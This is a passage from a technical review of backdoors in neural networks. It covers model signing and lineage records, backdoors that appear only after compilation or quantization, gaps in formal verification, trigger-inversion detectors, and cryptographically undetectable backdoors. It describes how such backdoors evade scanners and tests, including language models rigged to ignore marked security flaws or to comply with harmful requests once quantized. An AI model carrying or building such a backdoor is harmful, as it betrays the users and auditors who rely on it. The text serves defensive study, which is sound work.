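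A lineage record can also help a user find a graph backdoor in a fine-tuned copy. If the record identifies the base model by its hash, the user can download that exact model, verify its signature and compare its graph with the copy's. The user needs this comparison because the record alone doesn't show whether the graph was changed.

The claims in these records differ in how far a user can check them:

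| Claim | What the user can check | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| These files have these hashes | Hash the files again | The hash function |
| This account signed the model | The certificate and log entry | The login provider, Sigstore and the account's security |
| This service exported the model from this code | The service's signature; the export, if it is repeatable | The service and the export tool |
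| The model is a fine-tuned copy of this base model | The base model's hash and whether the graphs match | The account of the training |
| The publisher trained the model on this dataset | The dataset's hash, if the dataset is public | That training used this data and no other |
| The model scored 93 per cent on this test | The score, by running the test again | That the test covers what matters |

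Users could check more of these claims by repeating the training, but few could afford to do this for a large model, and many publishers don't release the training data.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose cryptographic methods that let a publisher prove whether a particular item is in a dataset without publishing the rest. These methods could help check claims about poisoned data, but they wouldn't reveal a graph backdoor, because an attacker can add one without changing the training data.

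### CoSAI's three levels

CoSAI treats every signed record as someone's claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes how someone made the model, and a property claim might give a test score. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim, and the user decides whether to believe A.

CoSAI then sets out three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing:

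| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | Signs each model as a sealed package, which ties its contents to the signer |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links the signed model to the models and other components it depends on |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Adds detailed records of development and properties, and uses them to accept or reject models automatically |

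At level 1, a company could detect a branch added to the goldfish classifier after signing. At level 2, it could also identify the base model and get the right reference graph. At level 3, it could automatically reject any classifier that wasn't exported by an approved build service, including one edited by hand.

The levels measure how much an organisation records and enforces, not how likely a model is to be free of backdoors. A dishonest publisher with a well-run signing system could reach level 3, while an honest hobbyist who signs nothing would not reach level 1. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells publishers to test their models as well.

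### Who signs, and who checks?

Nvidia is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. It says it has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, but users have to download the signature and Nvidia's certificate and verify the model themselves.

Google's Kaggle has tested a more automatic system. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs a model when its author uploads it, verifies the signature and displays the result. The article also says that OpenSSF's format has been integrated into Kaggle, but the details describe an experiment, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle verifies every model by default. The prototype uses the author's Kaggle account as the signing identity, which makes signing easy but lets anyone who steals the account replace a model and sign the replacement.

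Hugging Face has long offered a different system, in which publishers sign their changes to a repository with a personal key. Few did so in the early years. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21 per cent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face didn't publish users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on its own display of whether a signature was valid.

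Those figures are too old to describe late 2026, and they don't include OpenSSF signatures. There appears to be no published estimate of the share of popular models that now have one. Nvidia's catalogue shows that a large company can sign every model it publishes, but it is little evidence about the millions of models that other people publish elsewhere.

Verification seems to lag behind signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Red Hat distributes a tool that can verify a model before a server starts using it, but an administrator has to choose which servers it covers. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, but the proposal was still under review when he described it.

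Hashing a model as it downloads adds so little time that speed is not a good reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin measured this on a 140-gigabyte download, about the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters. The download alone took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to that time, while hashing it afterwards added 53 per cent, because the computer had to read everything from disk a second time. He hasn't yet measured how long checking the signature takes, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

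## Does a check on the file hold for the model that runs?

A signature covers the file a publisher released, and a graph viewer shows the graph stored in that file. Before the model runs, an exporter, compiler or compression tool often rewrites its graph or its numbers. A check on the earlier file holds for the model that runs only if those steps preserved whatever the user checked.

A backdoor already in the graph can survive these steps, as the security-camera backdoor did when its makers converted the model to ONNX and then to TensorRT. A backdoor can also appear during the steps, in a model that passed every earlier check.

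### How an honest conversion changes a model

Compilers speed up a model partly by merging operators. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give the example of a tiny model with two operators. The first multiplies the input by 0.1 and adds 0.3. The second subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

The compiler works out the constants in advance and keeps a single operator:

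0.1x + 0.2

If x is 2, both versions give 0.4. But a program that compares them line by line would report that the subtraction and division are missing and that 0.2 is not in the source. A compiler makes changes like this throughout a large model, so even a conversion without tampering would fail the comparison.

The two versions are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their last digits differ. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same calculation on two Nvidia chips. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905, because the chips group the additions differently.

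Chen and colleagues define three standards for deciding whether a compiled model matches the original:

- **Semantic equivalence:** both models give the same scores for every possible input.
- **Decision equivalence:** both give the same answer for every possible input, even if the scores differ slightly.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** both give the same answer for every input that somebody has tried.

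They then compiled three image classifiers with three popular compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. The scores changed in every case, by less than one part in a million, so no compiler met the first standard. All of them met the third, because the answers to all 100 test images stayed the same. Testing cannot confirm the second, because there are too many possible images to try.

### When the compiler is malicious

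In 1984, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could plant a backdoor in a program whose source code was clean. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applied his argument to machine learning by altering TVM, a widely used model compiler, so that it added a trigger detector and an override to each model it compiled.

A victim could get a model backdoored during compilation by downloading one that somebody else has compiled, or by installing a compiler that nobody has audited. An attacker might also contribute malicious code to an honest compiler project, for example as part of support for a new chip.

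For both images and text, the backdoor worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The text trigger was so rare that a search of all of Wikipedia found no match. Checking the training data, the weights or the original graph cannot reveal this backdoor, because it doesn't exist until the model is compiled.

The compiled file contains the backdoor, but finding it is hard. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code into something closer to source code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a section of 12,000, in a model with tens of thousands of lines. The added functions had revealing names, but names are an unreliable guide because Ghidra could not recover them for 114 other functions in the file. The researchers call detection from the compiled model "intractable in general", although possible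 for someone who already knows exactly how the attack works.

Auditing the compiler's source code could expose malicious code contributed by an attacker. But the malicious code contains no programming error for an automated tool to find, so somebody would have to read the source line by line. An audit also doesn't help a user who receives a compiled model, or a compiler without its source.

Metamorphic testing, a standard way to find compiler bugs, also fails. A tester changes a model in ways that shouldn't affect its outputs, compiles both versions and compares the results. Unless a test input contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive in both versions and the tester sees no difference.

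### When the compiler is honest and the model is not

Chen and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the compiler is official and unmodified but the publisher of the model is malicious. The victim downloads the model, tests it, scans it for backdoors and then compiles it. The publisher has chosen weights that make the model respond to a trigger only after compilation. In the main experiments, the publisher knows which compiler the victim will use.

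One study tested six image classifiers with three compilers on two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger had almost no effect, producing the attacker's chosen answer about as often as guessing would. Four established backdoor detectors, including one that tries to reconstruct the trigger, scored the models similarly to clean ones.

After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6 and 100 per cent. The paper's abstract rounds this up to 100 per cent for every model. The compiled and uncompiled models agreed on at least 99.9 per cent of clean images, so comparing their answers on those images would not have exposed the attack. The attack also worked with TensorRT and on two small language models.

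The researchers ran the detectors only on the uncompiled models, so the results don't show that a detector would miss the backdoor in a compiled one. But the same detectors may not run on compiled models, which usually lack the functions that calculate gradients. Many detectors need those functions.

Chen and colleagues also tested the 100 most-downloaded image models they could find on Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably changed the model's answer once it was compiled. They call these patterns "natural triggers", but they are not evidence that anyone tampered with the models. The researchers had searched for images on which each model was almost undecided between two answers, and the patterns were large. The result shows that popular models can fail the decision equivalence standard without any attacker.

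*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor works only when the prompt contains a trigger word and the victim runs the model with a particular speed-up switched on. The models made yes-or-no decisions about film reviews, medical treatments, robot actions and the use of tools.

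The average attack success rate was 85.1 per cent with PyTorch's compiler, 95.4 per cent with weights stored in 8 bits, and 61.7 per cent with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that replays a recorded sequence of operations. Without the compiler, the models answered 89.1 per cent of triggered prompts correctly. An auditor testing them that way would therefore have seen a wrong answer about one time in ten when using the trigger word, and would have had little to notice without knowing it.

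The success rates need some caution, because one unmodified model gave the attacker's answer to every medical question containing the trigger word. The attack also weakened when the victim's software differed from what the attacker planned for. When the researchers moved the models from PyTorch's compiler to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, average success fell to 55.3 per cent.

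Even the choice of chip can change a model's output. Möller and colleagues altered three image classifiers so that each misread a chosen photograph on one Nvidia chip and read it correctly on another. They tested five chip set-ups in pairs, and the attack succeeded in at least about 94 per cent of attempts, except with one pair that gave one of the classifiers exactly the same numbers.

Unlike a trigger that works on any photograph, this attack affects only images the attacker picked in advance, and its success rate dropped as the number of images grew. But an investigator who reran a misread photograph on a different chip could get the right answer and wrongly conclude that the model was fine.

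### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantizing a model changes its numbers far more than compiling it does. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) considers a victim who inspects a full-precision model, then converts it for mobile phones using standard tools at their default settings. The conversion activates a backdoor that had no effect during the inspection.

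*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) measured the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 before and after the victim reduced the weights to 4 bits. It rose from between 9 and 29 per cent at full precision to between 96 and 100 per cent at 4 bits, and clean accuracy did not fall. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the experiment and found a success rate above 90 per cent at 8 bits, again with a model that was vulnerable only at reduced precision.

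More recent work on language models removes the trigger. *ReQOR* (2026) describes models that misbehave whenever they are quantized. They may insert the attacker's content into their replies, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful ones that the full-precision model would refuse. These effects can appear in normal use, so a user who gives the quantized and full-precision versions the same prompts has a fair chance of noticing them, and this test is much easier than searching for an unknown trigger.

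Repeating the conversion would not expose any of these backdoors, because the conversion itself is honest and the two copies would match.

Quantization can also hide an ordinary backdoor from detectors. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences on models with a common type of weight backdoor. At 8 bits, the overall detection rate fell from an already low 20 per cent to zero, while the attack success rate stayed above 99 per cent. At 4 bits, the effect depended on the data. One detector still worked on traffic signs but failed completely on CIFAR-10. A detector's good results at full precision are therefore weak evidence that it will work on a quantized copy.

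### What a mathematical proof covers

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, whereas formal verification uses a program called a solver, which can prove a statement about a vast number of inputs at once. For an image classifier, the statement is usually that no small change to a given photograph will change the model's answer.

If x* is the photograph and ε is the largest permitted change, the solver tries to prove that

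label(x) = label(x*) for every image x with |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

where i runs through every colour value in the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A common choice of ε is 8/255, which lets each value move by at most 8 steps.

Suppose an attacker's trigger is a bright red square covering a mid-grey part of the photograph. Each covered pixel changes from (128, 128, 128) to (255, 0, 0). Its red value moves by 127 steps and its green and blue values by 128, which is about 16 times the limit. The image with the square is therefore outside the set the solver examined, and the proof does not apply to it.

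The proof can succeed even on a model with a graph backdoor. If the detector in the goldfish classifier stays at 0 for every image within 8 steps of the photograph, any statement that is true of the clean model on those images is also true of the tampered one.

Raising the limit enough to include the red square would make the proof fail for clean and tampered models alike. With a limit of 128 steps, an attacker could turn any photograph into the same plain grey image. The classifier can give that image only one answer, so no classifier could pass for both a photograph of a dog and one of a cat.

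### Proofs about an idealised model

A proof can also fail even in the cases it covers if the solver checks a different version of the model from the one that runs. Solvers usually analyse an idealised model that calculates with exact numbers, while the deployed model rounds them.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight well-known verifiers claimed to be sound, meaning that they never report a false statement as proved. The researchers argue that these verifiers are sound for the idealised model but not necessarily for the deployed one, because rounding depends on the hardware, the software and the order of the additions.

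Researchers tested this by adding backdoors to a small network that reads handwritten digits. The computing environment triggered the backdoors, regardless of the image. One network was 98.11 per cent accurate when it ran with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent accurate with 32-bit numbers.

The researchers gave the verifiers 100 test images, with a limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the network that failed at 32 bits, the verifiers that calculate with 64-bit numbers classified 94 to 97 of the images as safe. The same network misclassified nearly every digit in the 32-bit environment.

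Every verifier missed at least two of the backdoored networks. One of these networks never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so it shows a gap in the proofs but was not a working attack on those systems. All the verifiers caught the easiest backdoor.

Szász and colleagues write that their backdoors are "quite obvious to detect", because they use very large weights and don't depend on the input. An ordinary accuracy test in the affected environment would also have exposed the network that failed at 32 bits. The experiment is therefore evidence about what the proofs cover, but provides little evidence about how well an attacker could hide a backdoor.

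The researchers do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. They expect that a practical one would need a fixed environment and would have to follow that environment's exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations. Verifying the compiler instead would leave a similar gap. Chen and colleagues note that existing methods mainly check for logical errors, but the rounding differences their attack exploits can occur in a compiler that works correctly.

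### Checking the model that runs

Comparing the compiled graph with a reference from a clean compiler could expose a branch that a malicious compiler added. Depending on its settings, TVM either turns the whole model into machine code or leaves the top-level graph as readable text, which is much easier to review. Inspecting the graph won't reveal the attacks by Chen or Wang and their colleagues, which depend on the weights and leave the compiled graph looking normal.

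Tests should also use the version of the model that will run, with the same compiler, settings, number format and chip, because small differences can change how often a backdoor works. In *ProCerDCL* (2026), attack success rates with PyTorch's compiler were 71 and 84 per cent under the default settings, but 31 and 21 per cent when the compiler chose different low-level code. Chen and colleagues built a model whose backdoor worked 99.79 per cent of the time with one combination of compiler and hardware, but only about 10.8 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing, with five others. A test on any of those five would have missed the backdoor even if it had included the trigger.

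A defender can also rebuild the model with an independent compiler and compare the two versions' outputs. A signed build record helps by identifying the exact source and weights to start from. If the first compiler added a branch and the second did not, the outputs will differ on a triggered input. They will still match on ordinary test images, so a match on those images doesn't rule out a backdoor.

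The comparison is more useful when there is a suspicious input to test, such as a photograph that the deployed model misclassified. A company could also run both versions on every input and investigate cases where their outputs differ, but this would roughly double the computation.

One of the two versions being compared should be the uncompiled, full-precision model. Some of the backdoors that Chen and colleagues built for one compiler also worked with others, and one worked every time in all the settings they tried. Two compiled versions of that model would have given the same wrong answer, while the uncompiled model would have given a different one.

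Disagreement doesn't prove an attack either, because untampered compilers also have bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) cites reports of PyTorch's compiler producing wrong results without any warning, in one case by ignoring an instruction to change part of an array. Some errors depend on what the compiler did earlier. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) therefore compares results from the uncompiled model, a fresh compilation, and a compiler that still holds information from previous runs.

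If the weights are the concern, the user can fine-tune the model on trusted data before compiling it. Three of the teams tested this:

| Attack | Model | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 24.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 18.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 99.99% | 4.8% |
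| Wang and colleagues | Seven language models, average | 85.0% | 0.6% |
| Möller and colleagues | Three image classifiers | About 94% or more for most chip pairs | 0 to 6.0% after one step |

The three results for Chen and colleagues' attack are still above the rates for clean models, which were about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning was much more effective against the other two attacks, probably because they depend on tiny numerical differences that even a small change to the weights can disrupt. It does nothing against a malicious compiler, which adds its branch after fine-tuning.

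## Why does testing miss a rare trigger?

Unlike checks on the file, testing shows what the model does. A user can run a downloaded model on their own inputs without a reference graph, a signature or help from the publisher. But a graph backdoor with a reliable trigger detector activates only when the trigger appears, so testing misses it unless one of the inputs contains the trigger.

### What a clean test run proves

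Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of some kind of input, and a tester tries n inputs of that kind, picked at random. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a model fails on a fraction p of photographs, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen ones is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n. After 10,000 photographs without a failure, that limit is 0.03 per cent.

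That limit holds only for inputs picked the same way as the test set. It is an upper bound on how often the backdoor could go off by accident, which an attacker also wants to be rare. A model can fail on fewer than one in a billion ordinary photographs and still fail on every photograph the attacker has marked.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company has built in a backdoor that approves any application with certain tiny changes, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell those changes to customers who expect to be refused. Random spot-checks would miss the backdoor because genuine applications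 almost never contain the right combination.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tester sees no failures, but real models usually make some errors. The security camera in Ring and Divyanshu's experiment would have made about 2,300 errors in 10,000 tests even before anyone tampered with it, so a handful caused by a trigger would not stand out. Comparing each answer with a trusted copy's answer would expose them, because the two should agree even when both are wrong.

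Ordinary testing can find a backdoor with a common trigger. HiddenLayer's backdoor that changed "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian" would mislabel every German shepherd the model recognised. A user who checked accuracy for each breed would notice.

### How long would a blind search take?

The security camera's backdoor responds to a red square, but it checks only four pixels in the corner of the image. Each must be pure red, which in an 8-bit colour image means a red value of 255 and green and blue values of 0.

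Four pixels with three colour values each make 12 values, and each value takes 8 bits. If a tester filled the image with uniformly random pixels, the chance of hitting the trigger would be

(1/256)¹² = 2⁻⁹⁶

or about one in 7.9 × 10²⁸. A computer that tested a billion images per second would need about 2.5 trillion years, on average, to hit it once.

The chance that a real photograph sets off the backdoor differs from this probability because real images are not random. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a logo or computer drawing may well have a pure red corner. Noise and compression make four pixels of exactly that colour less likely in a photograph.

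The same regularity can help a tester who guesses what kind of trigger to look for. If every colour value in those four pixels is either 0 or 255, there are only 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, and a computer could try them all in moments. A plain red image would also activate the backdoor, but the tester might not realise it, because the backdoor makes the camera report that nobody is there, which is correct for that image. To detect the backdoor, the tester would have to add the red patch to pictures of people, or notice that the model's scores stayed exactly the same for different triggered images.

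With text, there are fewer possible triggers, but still far too many to test. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000³ possible three-token phrases, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴. A billion tests with one phrase each would cover 0.0008 per cent of them. If the backdoor recognises its phrase anywhere in a prompt, the tester can cover more by putting many phrases in each test. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token phrases, so a billion such prompts could cover up to 0.8 per cent. But this doesn't work on the backdoors that HiddenLayer built to switch off refusals, because they responded only to a phrase at the start of the prompt.

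If the trigger were a natural phrase, it would be easier to find than these figures suggest, because a tester could concentrate on phrases people use. But an attacker doesn't have to choose such a phrase, as Clifford and colleagues showed with the text trigger for their compiler backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

A tester can also search for the trigger by optimisation, a method called trigger inversion. The tester starts with any change to the input and adjusts it until it makes the model give one particular answer. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes the best-known version and gives the example of a face recogniser that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture.

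Neural Cleanse takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put every image in that class. The patch has two parts. A mask m sets how strongly to change each pixel, from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it), and a pattern r supplies the new colours. An image x with the patch applied becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·r

For class c, the tool chooses m and r to minimise

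average error of f(x′) when the desired answer is c + λ·(sum of the values in m)

The first term favors patches that work on many different images, the second favors small patches, and λ sets the balance between them.

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean model classify a typical picture of a dog as a goldfish should take a large patch. If a small patch has the same effect on every picture, something is probably wrong with the model. Neural Cleanse therefore compares patch sizes across classes and looks for one that is unusually small.

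Here is an example with seven classes and invented sizes:

| Class | Size of smallest patch | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 20 | 80 |
| Cat | 88 | 12 |
| Dog | 94 | 6 |
| Horse | 100 | 0 |
| Car | 104 | 4 |
| Ship | 110 | 10 |
| Bird | 115 | 15 |

The median size is 100. The median of the distances in the last column is 10, which is the median absolute deviation. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the remaining step, which divides the smallest patch's distance by this deviation and by a constant, 1.4826:

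80 / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.4

The result is the anomaly index. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if the index is above 2, so it would flag this model and name goldfish as the attacker's target.

Several studies of weight backdoors found problems with the method. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches that Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The search can also find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody has attacked. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed patch looked like an aeroplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable answer for the model to give.

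*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) tested backdoors that emerge when the user compresses a model. It found that a detection threshold of 2 sometimes produced a very high false alarm rate. It measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Neural Cleanse scored above 0.7 in only 7 of 36 attack settings, and it failed to identify the attacker's target class.

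The assumption about size can also be wrong, because some triggers warp the whole image slightly instead of covering part of it. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), a related method searched for a trigger between each pair of classes and used a threshold of 7. It caught every backdoored pair under most of the attacks tested, but had trouble with warping triggers because the reconstructed changes were small for both clean and backdoored pairs.

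### Why exact comparisons defeat the search

Trigger inversion depends on gradients. At each step, the optimiser calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's scores, then adjusts the pixels to raise the target score. A network that learned its trigger from poisoned data usually responds a little to a partial trigger, so each step towards the full trigger raises the target score and the optimiser can follow the gradient.

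The security camera's graph backdoor has no such slope, because it checks whether each colour value equals the one the attacker chose and outputs 1 only if all of them do. If a red value has to be 255, changing it from 200 to 201 or from 253 to 254 has no effect on the check.

The formula for a graph backdoor shows what this does to the search. The output is (1 − d(x))·f(x) + d(x)·t, where d(x) is the trigger detector's number and t is the attacker's answer. Its gradient with respect to one input value xᵢ is

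∂output/∂xᵢ = (1 − d(x))·∂f(x)/∂xᵢ + (t − f(x))·∂d(x)/∂xᵢ

Everywhere except at the trigger, d(x) is 0 and stays 0 when the input changes slightly, so the second term disappears. That leaves ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, the gradient of the clean model.

Unless Neural Cleanse's search lands on the trigger by luck, it takes the same steps on the tampered model as on the clean one, reconstructing the same patches and calculating the same anomaly index. It then flags the tampered model only if it would also wrongly flag the clean one, so its detection rate for such backdoors is no better than its false alarm rate.

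This argument applies only to detectors that check for an exact match. The detector in the first graph backdoor, by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, output a larger number the more closely a patch resembled its checkerboard, so an optimiser might have been able to use that number to search for the trigger. But that attack was untargeted, and Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that forces one chosen class.

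An exact comparison can be easy for a person to read even though it doesn't help an optimiser find the trigger. The graph contains the values used in the comparison, so a reviewer who finds it can copy them, build the trigger and run the model to confirm the backdoor. Graph inspection works well with testing here because it supplies the input that random testing would never reach.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, report what may be the only published test of Neural Cleanse on a graph backdoor. They added the backdoor to ResNet-18, using a trigger that changes pixel values across the image by at most one step out of 255. No class had an anomaly index above 2, so Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor.

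The result fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of missing gradients. The trigger is spread over the whole image, so a method that looks for small patches could have missed it even with gradients. Ma and colleagues also overstate their case when they call the trigger undetectable by advanced tools. They assume that the attacker has packaged the model so that users cannot see its graph, but a user who could see it would find an extra connection leading from the input image.

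The other evaluations of trigger inversion described here used weight backdoors, as did Chen and colleagues when they ran four detectors on models whose backdoors became active after compilation. Childress and colleagues write that trigger inversion rarely deals with malicious logic in the graph. They are probably right, but there is little experimental evidence either way.

### Looking for traces of training

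Some detectors examine the values inside a network while it processes data. Poisoned training often causes inputs containing the trigger to produce unusual patterns in these values, and a detector can look for those patterns without reconstructing the trigger.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software that looks for attacks on computer networks. Its model uses 121 measurements of a connection to classify it as malicious or benign. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model labels any connection benign if its packets contain a certain setting.

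For every connection in a dataset, the method calculates how much each measurement contributed to the answer:

contribution = slope × value

The slope is the gradient of the model's output with respect to that measurement. The method then groups connections with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one. If one measurement dominates the answers in a small group, a specialist decides whether it is a backdoor or a harmless quirk of the data, so the method's false alarm rate depends partly on that person's judgment.

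The method needs data that already contains the trigger. In the experiments, it was enough for 1 per cent of the examples to contain it. Somebody who suspects a poisoned training set has such data, but people who download a finished model usually have only clean examples.

On clean examples, a graph backdoor with a sound detector leaves the model's slopes unchanged, so there would be no unusual group to find. On triggered examples, the model returns a fixed answer, so all the slopes, and therefore all the contributions, would be zero. A group like that should be easy to spot, but it wouldn't show which measurement contained the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues did not test this, and they limit their claims to networks with a standard structure and backdoors planted by poisoning.

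Language models allow similar checks. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) studied a weight backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between two chosen marks. If a company used the model to review code, an attacker could put the marks around a security flaw and the model would not report it. Russinovich trained versions of this backdoor into six models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters.

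How easily a tester can detect it depends on what they know:

- **The tester knows the marks.** They can put a fact between the marks and ask the model about it. The original 120-billion-parameter model recovered all eight facts in such a test, and the backdoored version recovered none.
- **The tester doesn't know the marks and sees only the model's replies.** The replies to ordinary documents are almost the same as the original model's, so there is nothing to notice.
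- **The tester can read the model's internal values and has a list of possible marks.** They can check how the model treats text inside each pair.

The last check, which measures the model's attention, worked well. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words when it produces the next one. The backdoored models paid much less attention to text inside the real marks than to the text just before it. In one small model, the ratio of the first to the second fell from 1.97 to 0.42. When Russinovich tested 192 candidate marks, the real ones ranked first in every backdoored model. But the method could find the marks only if they were on the list of candidates.

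A list of 192 is tiny compared with the 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token phrases, and the check mainly helps someone who already suspects a particular convention. The check ranked the real marks first, but measuring its false alarm rate would require running it on many clean models.

The check relies on a trace left by training, the model's low attention to the marked text. Russinovich found that this came from a training penalty for attending to that text. Without the penalty, attention stayed closer to normal, but a simple classifier could recover the hidden text from the model's internal values 57 to 79 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent by guessing. Removing one trace created the other, though Russinovich doesn't claim that this must always happen.

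A graph backdoor that only replaces the final answer would leave both measurements normal. If the graph directly blocked attention to the marked text, the ratio would be exactly zero. Russinovich built such a block openly, as a safeguard. A tester who tried the right marks would notice it even more easily than the trained backdoor.

### Has TrojAI tested graph backdoors?

Researchers can also train a detector on a large collection of clean and backdoored models until it can tell the two groups apart. It may pick up patterns that nobody thought to describe, but its results on one kind of backdoor don't show how it will perform on another. If all the backdoored examples had poisoned weights, for instance, the detector was never trained to recognize an added branch.

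TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, supplies collections of this kind and tests detectors on them in rounds. Childress and colleagues write that Round 15, in 2024, was the first to use backdoors in the graph instead of patches on images. If so, that round's results would be the best available evidence on whether learned detectors can find graph backdoors.

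The claim needs to be confirmed from the programme's own records, because the survey lists it among "real-world incidents" although TrojAI's models are made for research, and the survey was also unreliable about Protect AI's scan results. Without details of the models in that round, good TrojAI scores are evidence only about weight backdoors.

### A trigger that only the attacker can make

The red square is hard to find by chance, but anyone who learns what it is can use it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that avoids this by building a digital signature check into the model. Digital signatures are the same cryptographic tool that publishers use to sign model files.

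The attacker keeps the secret key for producing signatures, and the model contains the public key for checking them. The backdoor checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the backdoor determines the model's answer. The attacker can get any loan application approved by changing a few digits so that they form a valid signature for the rest.

Random testing fails because valid signatures are extremely rare. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method of choosing inputs will work either. The backdoored model and the original disagree only on inputs that carry a valid signature. An efficient program that found such an input would therefore have forged a signature without the secret key, which a secure scheme makes infeasible.

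The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate these functions easily but cannot feasibly reverse them, where "feasibly" means in a time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, so a tester who rejected the theorem for that reason would also have to stop trusting signed software. A tester with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature.

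The proof holds even if the tester can read the whole model. The graph would show the public key and the checking procedure, but neither reveals how to make a signature. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help either, because a signature for one message is useless for another. A company that recorded a successful attack could block that exact input, but the attacker could make a new one.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements a version for image classifiers, so the idea works in practice.

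Although the theorem rules out finding the trigger, the earlier methods of graph inspection could still find the backdoor's branch. Goldwasser and colleagues write that they make "no effort to hide the signature scheme" from someone who can inspect the model. An image classifier has no obvious need to check digital signatures, so a reviewer who recognised the procedure would have strong evidence of tampering without activating the backdoor.

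The theorem also has little bearing on ordinary backdoors. The paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, but the proof covers only backdoors built in this way. A tester who guesses an ordinary trigger, such as a red square, a checkerboard or a fixed phrase, will find the backdoor. The theorem does rule out a general test that could clear any model from any publisher by running it on enough inputs.

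### When the tester can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who has the complete model and the training data, but this result covers a much narrower set of models.

The main result concerns networks with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. For an input x, the network calculates

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

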